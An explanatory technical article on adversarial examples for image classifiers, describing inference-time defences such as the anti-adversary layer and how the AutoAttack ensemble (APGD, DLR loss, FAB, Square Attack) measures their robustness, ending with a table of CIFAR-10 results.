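# Defences that shift the input at inference time, and whether they mislead AutoAttack

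## Adversarial examples and defences that compute at inference time

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to one the classifier gets right. Adversarial examples are usually studied in image classifiers. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinary network's accuracy is 94.78% on unaltered photographs and 0.0% when an attacker can shift every pixel by about 3% of its range, a change that people can hardly see.

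Most defences change how the network is trained and add nothing at inference time. A smaller group keeps the trained network as it is and runs an extra computation on every input image to try to undo any changes an attacker has made. Some of these inference-time defences had reported gains of 20 percentage points or more on the field's standard test. In many cases, later attacks eliminated most or all of the gain, for reasons that involve both the test and the defences.

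### What counts as an adversarial example

A classifier f takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns K numbers called logits, one for each class. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, giving class k, whose logit is zₖ, the probability pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose true class is y. It is close to zero when p_y is near 1, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Most experiments on these defences use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

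A threat model sets out what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe it by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal here is nearly always the same: any wrong answer will do. As for capabilities, the attacker may add a perturbation δ to x so long as

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the left-hand side is the largest change to any single pixel value. The literature calls the set of allowed images a ball around x. For CIFAR-10 the customary ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale on which image files store brightness. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it is usually 4/255. An image x + δ inside the ball is an adversarial example for f if f classifies x correctly but the largest logit of f(x + δ) belongs to some class other than y.

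That definition does not depend on how the attacker found δ. The adversarial examples of a deterministic classifier are a fixed set of points that exist whether or not anyone finds them. Shrinking this set is therefore different from making its members harder to find, and a defence can do either.

The ball only roughly models what real attackers can do, since they might rotate a picture or replace half of it. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but argue that a precise limit makes claims testable and that a classifier which fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

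### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right at every point of the ball, including the original image. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches the ball for an adversarial example, and count the images the classifier still gets right.

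Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. Anyone can confirm the 300 failures by running the classifier on the altered images. For the other 600, we know only that this attack found no adversarial examples, and a better attack might find them for some or all of those images. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and how tight it is depends on the quality of the attack.

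The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It usually starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) ).

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has changed too much back inside the ball. After enough steps, the loss is often high enough that the prediction changes.

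Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, show how much the choice of attack can matter. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained to resist attacks, was 87.3% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and to 45.8% against twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten points.

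Later attacks can also lower a figure that has stood for years. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published network from the same group and measured a robust accuracy of 44.04%, down from the reported 47.04%. They used AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning for a new model and has since become the standard test. AutoAttack's results are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the MeanSparse model at 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first for CIFAR-10, but an attack fitted to its design lowered this to 73.10%, below the current leader's 73.71%.

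For some networks, a verification method can prove that no adversarial example exists around a given image. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. One small network on RobustBench has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Almost every other figure in the field rests on attacks alone. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since a defence has to hold against every possible attack, and they want authors to try as hard as they can to break their own work before publishing it.

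### What the attacker can use

PGD needs gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the network. In a white-box attack like this, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence, and can differentiate through both the network and the defence. Other attacks need less access.

A score-based attack sends images to the classifier and reads the logits or probabilities. It can try a random change, keep it if the score of the true class drops, and repeat. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. A change that leaves the label the same gives no information, so these attacks need many more queries, but a defence that only distorts the scores has no effect on them. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ on another network and then tries it on the target. The attack's success depends on how similar the two networks are. With seven steps of PGD, Mądry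 and colleagues reduced their network's accuracy to 50.0% using its own gradients. Its accuracy was 64.2% with perturbations from a separately trained copy and 86.0% with perturbations from a copy trained only on ordinary images.

White-box attacks should be the strongest of these because they have the most information. When an attack without gradients outperforms a white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues treat this result as strong evidence of gradient masking, meaning that the defence has made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

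Evaluations differ in how much the attacker knows about the defence, which is a separate question from access to the weights. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) likewise argue that a convincing threat model must give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. Some recent work assumes a less informed attacker. *FPT-Noise* (2025) defends CLIP, a widely used model that classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions. Its main evaluation gives the attacker CLIP's weights but no knowledge that a defence is running, which amounts to a transfer attack from the undefended model. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to such an attacker the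 bare minimum, and no indication of how well a defence will work once people know about it.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most dependable defence so far is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst image in each ball:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

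During training, PGD perturbs each batch of images, and the network learns from the perturbed images with their correct labels. The trained network is a static defence because it classifies in one pass with fixed weights, like an ordinary network.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 95.2% with ordinary training, about eight points more than the attack-resistant version. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and found an average loss of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. The best recent models do much better than the average, and the current CIFAR-10 leader reaches 93.68% on ordinary images. Even so, someone who expects few attacks may well be unwilling to accept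 any loss. A defence that could be added to a finished network, with no retraining and no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, would be very attractive.

### Running an optimisation on the input

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, argued that static defences are at a disadvantage because the attacker can go on optimising after the defender has stopped. Their answer was a dynamic defence, which runs an optimisation of its own on whatever arrives at inference time. In the simplest arrangement the defended classifier is a composition,

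g(x) = f(T(x)),

where f is the base classifier, already trained and left unchanged, and T is the optimisation, which takes an image and returns a slightly different one. The difference T(x) − x is the counter-perturbation. Alfarra, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, for instance, let T search for the small change that makes f most confident in the class it already predicts.

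The defender never has the original image to compare with and cannot tell which inputs are attacked, so T has to run on every input, including clean images. To fool g, an attacker needs a δ inside the ball for which f(T(x + δ)) gives the wrong class. The limit ε applies only to the attacker, so the defender may choose a larger counter-perturbation. Among the nine dynamic defences that Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, one uses a limit of 8/255, the same as the attacker's, and another uses twice that.

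Seven of those nine change the input. The other two leave the image unchanged and alter the model's parameters or internal activations instead. A model-changing defence has the form g(x) = f(x; θ + Δ(x)), where the optimisation produces the adjustment Δ. Wang and colleagues' method, dent, changes both the model and the input. It adjusts a small set of scaling parameters inside the network, and the amount of blur on the image, until the predictions become more confident. It also works on batches of 128 images and resets between them, so the answer for one image can depend on which others are in its batch. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of defences for CLIP and similar models, makes the same division between methods that update parameters at inference and those that leave them fixed.

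Croce, Gowal and colleagues describe two possible benefits of this extra computation in the slides for their study. Clean accuracy might be preserved, because the optimisation can treat a clean image differently from an attacked one, and robust accuracy might rise, because the defence changes along with the attack. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) aims for both. It adds noise to each image and uses how CLIP's internal features drift to decide how strong a correction to apply. It also checks whether the predictions stay stable under mild shifts of the image to decide whether to correct it at all.

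In the 2022 study, the nine defences multiplied the inference time per image by between 2 and 518, with a median of 46. The slowest runs a five-step optimisation eleven times, with different limits on the counter-perturbation, and keeps the best result. Each step needs two forward and two backward passes through the network, so the defence makes 110 of each before it classifies the image. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) criticises the heavy use of time and memory by defences that tune CLIP's text prompts for each image, and proposes a counter-perturbation instead.

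A slow defence is also slow to attack, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a classifier is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. The delay does make testing harder, and so does the structure of T. An attacker who wants the gradient of g has to differentiate through every step of the defender's optimisation, which can take a lot of computation or fail numerically. For this reason, the *RobustBench* paper by Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers with an optimisation loop at inference, on which no standard test was known to work.

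SODEF, a dynamic defence that did reach the leaderboard, changes the model by passing the network's features through a layer that solves a differential equation. Its base classifier has a best-known robust accuracy of 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, adding SODEF appears to raise this to 71.28%. But when Croce and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on the base classifier, accuracy fell to 64.20%, lower than without SODEF.

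Any defence of the form g(x) = f(T(x)) therefore raises two questions. When f has an adversarial example within ε of x, does T remove it, or does g also have one within ε of x? If g does have one, will a fixed ensemble of attacks find it?

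## How AutoAttack works

By 2020 it was hard to tell which published defences worked, because new attacks kept breaking them. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could badly overstate robustness. Croce and Hein wanted a test with no settings to choose, so that the result would depend as little as possible on who ran it.

Croce and Hein saw three weaknesses in the usual practice of running PGD and reporting the accuracy that remained. PGD's step size stays fixed throughout the attack, and a poor choice makes the attack weak. PGD also usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. Finally, most papers used only PGD or weaker versions of it, so a defence that happened to block this kind of search looked robust.

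AutoAttack runs APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two different losses. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on over 50 models from 35 papers, with the same settings every time. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of a figure obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and a classifier of handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. Some papers had used only part of the test set, which might explain a difference of about one point, but not one of 30.

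### APGD: PGD with an automatic step size

PGD with a large step crosses the ball quickly but keeps jumping over the best points, while a small step may never take it far from where it started. The best step size varies between networks, and extra iterations do not make up for a bad choice because the loss usually levels off early.

APGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of iterations, which is 100 in AutoAttack. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball, so a single step can take a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step of size η from xₜ to a point uₜ₊₁, and then blends this step with the previous move:

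xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (uₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).

As before, Π moves the image back inside the ball. The last term is momentum, which adds a quarter of the previous move to steady the search while the steps are still large.

At certain checkpoints, the attack checks whether to halve η. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores with large steps for a long time and can adjust η more often towards the end.

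Either of two conditions triggers a halving:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means fewer than 17 of the 22 steps.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then. This catches a search that is going round in a cycle, where most steps raise the loss a little and an occasional step loses all the gains.

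After halving its step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. For ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and four halvings reduce it to 1/255, a single brightness level.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. It lost mostly to PGD with a fixed step of 2ε, on defences that seemed to make gradients misleading. Steps that large amount to a kind of random search. The automatic step size brought a modest average gain. The PGD version that did best most often reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. Changing the loss made a bigger difference, lowering APGD's average to 48.53%.

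### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

For an image of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ.

The logit gradients ∇ₓ z show how to change the input to lower the score of the true class and raise the others. In the loss gradient, each is multiplied by a factor that depends on the classifier's confidence. As p_y approaches 1, the factor for the true class, p_y − 1, and the factors for the other classes, pᵢ, all approach zero. The loss gradient therefore approaches zero too, however useful the logit gradients are.

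PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would still work with a tiny gradient in exact arithmetic, but computers can round the gradient to zero. Suppose the true class's logit is 110 higher than every other logit. The other classes' probabilities are then around e⁻¹¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁸, which is smaller than any positive number the usual 32-bit format can hold. The computer stores them as zero and p_y as exactly 1. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, so PGD leaves the input unchanged.

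A classifier can get into this state without being any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 pushes its confidence to 1 almost everywhere but changes none of its predictions, so it has the same adversarial examples. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) report that PGD on the cross-entropy loss left a published CIFAR-10 network with 90.2% robust accuracy. When they divided its logits by a million and ran the same attack, robust accuracy fell to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%.

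APGD's adjustable step does not help here, because any step multiplied by a zero gradient is zero. On the same defence, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%. AutoAttack still includes cross-entropy, partly because it did best against randomised defences. Maximising this loss lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class, which matters because a classifier whose output varies from run to run may recover from an attack that only just changes the prediction.

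### The DLR loss

The second APGD attack uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by such rescaling. They call it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = − ( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ ).

Here z_π₁ is the largest logit and z_π₃ the third largest. The numerator is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. When the classifier is right, the numerator is positive and the loss is negative. The loss becomes positive once another class has a larger logit than the true class. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged because the constant cancels within each difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant also leaves it unchanged, because the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor.

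A classifier with four classes might output logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true one. The lead is 5 − 3 = 2, the denominator is 5 − 1 = 4, and the loss is −0.5. The table shows how the loss and the softmax probability change when the logits change.

| Logits, true class first | What changed | DLR | p_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | starting point | −0.5 | 0.86 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 | added 10 | −0.5 | 0.86 |
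| 500, 300, 100, 0 | multiplied by 100 | −0.5 | rounds to 1 |
| 3.6, 3.8, 1, 0 | successful attack | +0.07 | 0.43 |

In the third row, the cross-entropy gradient has gone, while the DLR loss still has a usable slope.

An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR. It avoids the softmax but still scales with the logits. In Croce and Hein's comparison, attacks using it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

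AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to raise one particular wrong class t above the true one:

Targeted DLR = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 ).

The denominator has to change because, if t were the third-ranked class, the old denominator would equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1 however the attack changed the image. With the new denominator, targeting the third class in the example gives a loss of −4/4.5, or about −0.89, which does vary with the image.

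The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means all the wrong classes. Targeting one class at a time was much stronger than trying to cause any error. The targeted version did better on 35 of 36 models for colour photographs, and it lowered one model's robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

### FAB: the nearest boundary

APGD searches a ball of fixed size around the original image for the point with the highest loss. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the misclassified image closest to the original. The attack succeeds if that image lies within ε of the original. One run of FAB also gives an estimate of robust accuracy for every other value of ε.

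At its current point, FAB treats each logit as a linear function of the pixels. The boundary between the true class y and another class l then becomes a flat surface, and the smallest change per pixel that reaches it is

d = | z_l − z_y | / ‖ ∇ₓ z_l − ∇ₓ z_y ‖₁,

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of all entries of the gradient difference. If the true class leads by 2 and the entries add up to 100, changing every pixel by 0.02 should be enough. That is about 5/255, well inside the usual limit.

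A real network is not linear, so FAB has to repeat this step. Each time, it finds the point on the flat surface nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Including the original's point keeps the search from drifting unnecessarily far away. FAB goes slightly past the surface to make sure it crosses the true boundary. Whenever the new image is misclassified, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original and starts again from there, so the perturbations it finds tend to shrink. It finishes with a short search along the line to the original image.

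Rescaling the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor, so FAB takes the same path whatever the scale. On the network that kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 0.3% with FAB, without adjusting anything.

The basic version of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every iteration, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers only the boundary with one chosen class. FAB is also weak against randomised defences because it returns images on or just beyond the boundary, where a slight change in the classifier can restore the correct answer.

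### Square Attack: random search on the scores

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the classifier's scores. It measures progress by the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The goal is to push the margin below zero.

The attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, shifting each colour channel of each stripe at random by +ε or −ε. Convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier, are particularly sensitive to such stripes. The attack then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, adds +2ε or −2ε to each colour channel inside it, and clips the result back into the ball, so nearly every pixel stays at one end of its allowed range. It keeps each new square only if the margin falls.

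The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 29 pixels across to 4 with AutoAttack's settings on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image. Their shape matters because a convolutional network applies small square filters to patches of an image, and a solid square completely covers more of these patches than scattered pixels can. On an ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when they changed the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

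Square Attack never computes a gradient, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. On a digit classifier with masked gradients, a single run of PGD left robust accuracy at 62.4%, and PGD took 10,000 restarts to lower it to 4.1%. Square Attack reached 6.1% in one run. However, it still relies on informative changes in the classifier's scores, because it can only keep a square that measurably lowers the margin.

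### Running the four together

Croce and Hein (2020) list three versions of the attack in *AutoAttack*, the documentation for their code. The standard version dates from August 2020, when they replaced the untargeted forms of APGD-DLR and FAB with targeted ones.

| Attack | Standard | Plus | Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | one run | 5 restarts | one run, 20 gradients averaged |
| APGD-DLR, untargeted | no | 5 restarts | one run, 20 gradients averaged |
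| APGD-DLR, targeted | 9 classes | 9 classes | no |
| FAB, untargeted | no | 5 restarts | no |
| FAB, targeted | 9 classes | 9 classes | no |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries | no |

The "plus" version takes more compute. The "rand" version is for classifiers with a random component. At each step it computes the gradient 20 times and follows the average, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EoT). It leaves out FAB because of the boundary problem. In the 2020 study, the attacks on randomised defences gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven.

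The standard version runs four attacks in sequence: APGD-CE, targeted APGD-DLR, targeted FAB and Square Attack. Once an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, the later attacks skip that image. The order affects how much compute the evaluation takes but has little effect on the result, since an image counts as non-robust if any of the four attacks succeeds.

AutoAttack needs more computation when the classifier is more robust. If APGD-CE succeeds on an image, that image takes at most about 200 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. If every attack fails, the image takes about 200 passes for APGD-CE, 1,800 for the nine targeted runs, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack, about 9,700 in total.

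Each of the four attacks does poorly on some model, but they seldom do poorly on the same one. In the 2020 study, APGD-CE trailed the best of the four on a model by as much as 89 percentage points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. Targeted APGD-DLR always trailed by less than 12. Attacks of similar strength can also succeed on different images. On one network, targeted APGD-DLR left 33.61% of images correctly classified and FAB left 31.19%, while the ensemble left 29.35%.

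The k-winners-take-all defence shows both the benefit and the limits of this variety. It makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide for an attack. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples, and targeted APGD-DLR reduced robust accuracy to 32.34%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and the full ensemble to 18.50%. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack twice the queries and ten restarts, which reduced robust accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. AutoAttack had shown that the defence was much weaker than reported, but its figure was still around ten points too high.

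On ordinary robust models, the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, add very little. Melis, Scionis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Less is More?* (2025). On one adversarially trained network, APGD-CE succeeded on 28.6% of the images, and targeted APGD-DLR raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack did not raise it further, but they increased the average number of passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. But on a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

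Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models and the full ensemble where gradient masking is suspected. Running only the APGD attacks saves a lot of computation when evaluating adversarial training, which is well understood. It is risky for a new kind of defence, because Square Attack may be the attack that reveals the masking.

### A minimal test, and how people use it now

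Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack. It was meant to catch most bad evaluations with little computation and no expert tuning. In September 2021 they added automatic warnings for classifiers on which the standard version may not be enough. Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard evaluation in RobustBench, but they also invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly to stop new defences from being fitted to this one test.

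Testing on AutoAttack has since become almost compulsory. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls it an "unwritten rule". Bunzel's comparison included 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, published between 2018 and 2024, each with an AutoAttack score. Later descriptions of AutoAttack are also more favourable than its creators' own. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of robustness.

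Some reported AutoAttack figures come from a reduced version of the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. It estimates that this raised accuracy by about 0.5% compared with the leaderboard. The difference is harmless when all the models in a comparison are tested the same way, but it can matter when a new defence claims to lead by half a point.

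AutoAttack can also be too strong for comparing models, which is a separate complaint from overestimated robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many ordinary image classifiers and found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. This left little difference between their scores, so the study used weaker attacks.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to AutoAttack's fixed design. It tests a single ε, does not indicate how far its result might be from the worst case, and offers no way to trade computation against accuracy. Changing ε moved all ten ImageNet models in their study by at least two places in the rankings. They propose ensembles of attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest perturbation. With 12,000 passes per image, these ensembles did better than AutoAttack under some other measures of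 distance. But under the usual limit on each pixel, AutoAttack's figures were still 0.2 points lower on average across 13 models not used to build the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues concede that their attacks all depend on gradients and cannot properly assess a defence that masks gradients.

The more serious problem for defences that compute something at inference time is that a fixed ensemble of attacks is not tailored to how they work. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes SAFER, a method for protecting models that keep adjusting themselves after deployment. The paper tests SAFER on AutoAttack examples computed on a separate model and then transferred. It also tests an attack aimed at the defended system itself, which averages gradients over the system's random variation. With one gradient sample per step, accuracy fell from around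 80–84% to 13–18%, and with eight samples it fell to 6–7%.

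## The anti-adversary layer: moving an input deeper into its predicted class

The anti-adversary layer is the only one of the nine dynamic defences that Croce and colleagues examined that uses neither an extra network nor randomness. It just takes a few gradient steps on the input using the base classifier, so it is the easiest defence to use for understanding what a counter-perturbation does. Alfarra and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2021 and published the full version of *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* in 2022.

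The layer works like PGD in reverse: its steps lower the loss for the class that the classifier already predicts.

### The algorithm

The defender chooses a number of steps K and a step size α. For each incoming image x, the defended classifier g does the following:

1. It runs the base classifier f on x and records the predicted class ŷ, which is the pseudo-label.
2. It sets the counter-perturbation γ₀ to zero.
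3. It repeats this update K times, with the cross-entropy loss as L:

γₖ₊₁ = γₖ − α · sign( ∇ L(f(x + γₖ), ŷ) ).

4. It returns f(x + γ_K) as its answer.

The pseudo-label stays the same throughout. The defender has to use it because the true class is unknown. Unlike PGD, the algorithm has no projection, so only the number and size of the steps limit the counter-perturbation.

Alfarra and colleagues usually set K = 2 and α = 0.15, so each of the two steps moves every colour value of every pixel up or down by about 38 of its 255 brightness levels. The second step either repeats the first or reverses it, so each value normally ends up about 77 levels away or unchanged, whereas the attacker may change it by at most eight.

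The first run of f provides both the pseudo-label and the loss for the first gradient, so the procedure takes K + 1 forward passes and K backward passes. With the usual K = 2, that is three forward passes and two backward passes, compared with one forward pass for an undefended classifier. Alfarra and colleagues call the added computation marginal for small K. Croce and colleagues measured an inference time eight times that of the base classifier, and noticed that the original code makes one unnecessary forward pass.

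### Why distance from the boundary should help

An attack succeeds by pushing an image across the boundary between two classes. If the layer first moves the image away from that boundary, the attacker should have to push it further.

In the earlier example for FAB, the true class leads by 2, and changing every pixel value by 0.02 closes the gap. If the classifier is linear, two layer steps of 0.15 raise the lead to 32. An attacker starting from the shifted image would have to change every value by 0.32, about ten times the limit. But real attackers have to alter the image before it enters the layer.

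For the same reason, the layer should not harm clean accuracy. When f classifies an image correctly, the pseudo-label is the true class, so lowering the loss for that class only makes f more confident in the right answer. This assumes that each step lowers the loss. A gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so a step of 38 brightness levels could overshoot, although clean accuracy hardly changed in the experiments.

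### The theorem about SimBA

Alfarra and colleagues support their reasoning with a theorem about SimBA, a score-based attack that Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. SimBA picks a random direction q from a fixed set, such as a change to one colour value of one pixel. It takes a step of size s in that direction, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it picks another direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, SimBA needed a median of 944 queries. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes it as a strong baseline.

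The theorem concerns a slightly modified SimBA that can draw the same direction twice and always tries both signs. This version is identical to a general optimisation method called stochastic three points. Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, had worked out how many steps are enough for that method to reach a point where the function is nearly flat. Applied to an attack on f, their result gives

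N_f = (ℓ_max − ℓ₀) / [ (ρ/n − Ms/2) · s ].

Here ℓ₀ is the loss on the original image and ℓ_max is its highest possible value. The image has n colour values, ρ is the gradient size that counts as nearly flat, and M limits how quickly the gradient can change. Each step takes two queries.

The theorem then compares N_f with N_g, the corresponding number for the defended classifier, under these assumptions:

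- The loss is smooth, which means that a finite M exists.
- The attacker can change the image by any amount, with no limit ε.
- The attacker's steps are small, with s below ρ/(nM).
- The layer takes one step, along the same direction q that the attacker has just drawn. Its size is (1 − c)s, where c is less than 1.
- If moving one way along q raises the loss, moving the other way lowers it. This condition appears only in the appendix to *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*.

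The attacker moves forward by s, and the layer moves back by (1 − c)s, leaving a net step of cs. Putting cs in place of s in the formula gives

N_g / N_f = (ρ/n − Ms/2) / [ (ρ/n − cMs/2) · c ].

For c between 0 and 1, this ratio is greater than 1. If the layer cancels half of each step, the attack needs between 1.3 and 2 times as many steps, depending on s. If it cancels nine tenths, the factor is between about 5 and 10. When the layer's step is at least as large as the attacker's, the attack makes no progress, and the theorem gives an infinite number of queries. The appendix also has a white-box version of the theorem, in which the attacker follows the gradient and the layer takes one gradient step back.

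The layer in the theorem differs from the one in the experiments, which follows its own gradient over all the pixels and has no access to the q the attacker has drawn. A more serious problem is that the proof adds the layer's step to the attacker's image, so each round of the attack starts from an image the layer has already pushed back. In a real system, the layer shifts a copy of the image inside the classifier and discards it after use. The attacker's image keeps every change made so far, and the layer starts again from that image at the next query.

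The step counts are also weaker evidence than they appear. Alfarra and colleagues treat N_f as the minimum number of steps an attacker needs, but Bergou and colleagues proved only that N_f steps are enough. The ratio therefore compares two upper limits, and the attack might take far fewer steps than either. Reaching a nearly flat point also does not mean that the predicted class has changed, because the loss can be flat where the classifier is right. SimBA can also succeed where the loss is still steep.

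Even if every assumption held, the theorem would only describe how long one kind of search takes. It does not involve ε, so it cannot show that g has fewer adversarial examples than f. Alfarra and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the layer can look for an image that fools f, and that this image will also fool g.

### Results under AutoAttack

Alfarra and colleagues added the layer to five published CIFAR-10 networks without retraining them. All five were adversarially trained, but in different ways. ImageNet-Pre starts from a network trained on ImageNet, TRADES and MART add terms to the loss, HYDRA removes some of the network's connections, and AWP also perturbs the weights during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the full test set, with ε = 8/255 for AutoAttack.

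| Base classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with layer | AutoAttack, alone | AutoAttack, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92 | 84.88 | 53.11 | 71.71 |
| ImageNet-Pre | 87.11 | 87.11 | 55.31 | 76.01 |
| MART | 87.50 | 87.50 | 56.75 | 76.76 |
| HYDRA | 88.98 | 88.95 | 57.64 | 76.39 |
| AWP | 88.25 | 88.25 | 60.53 | 79.21 |

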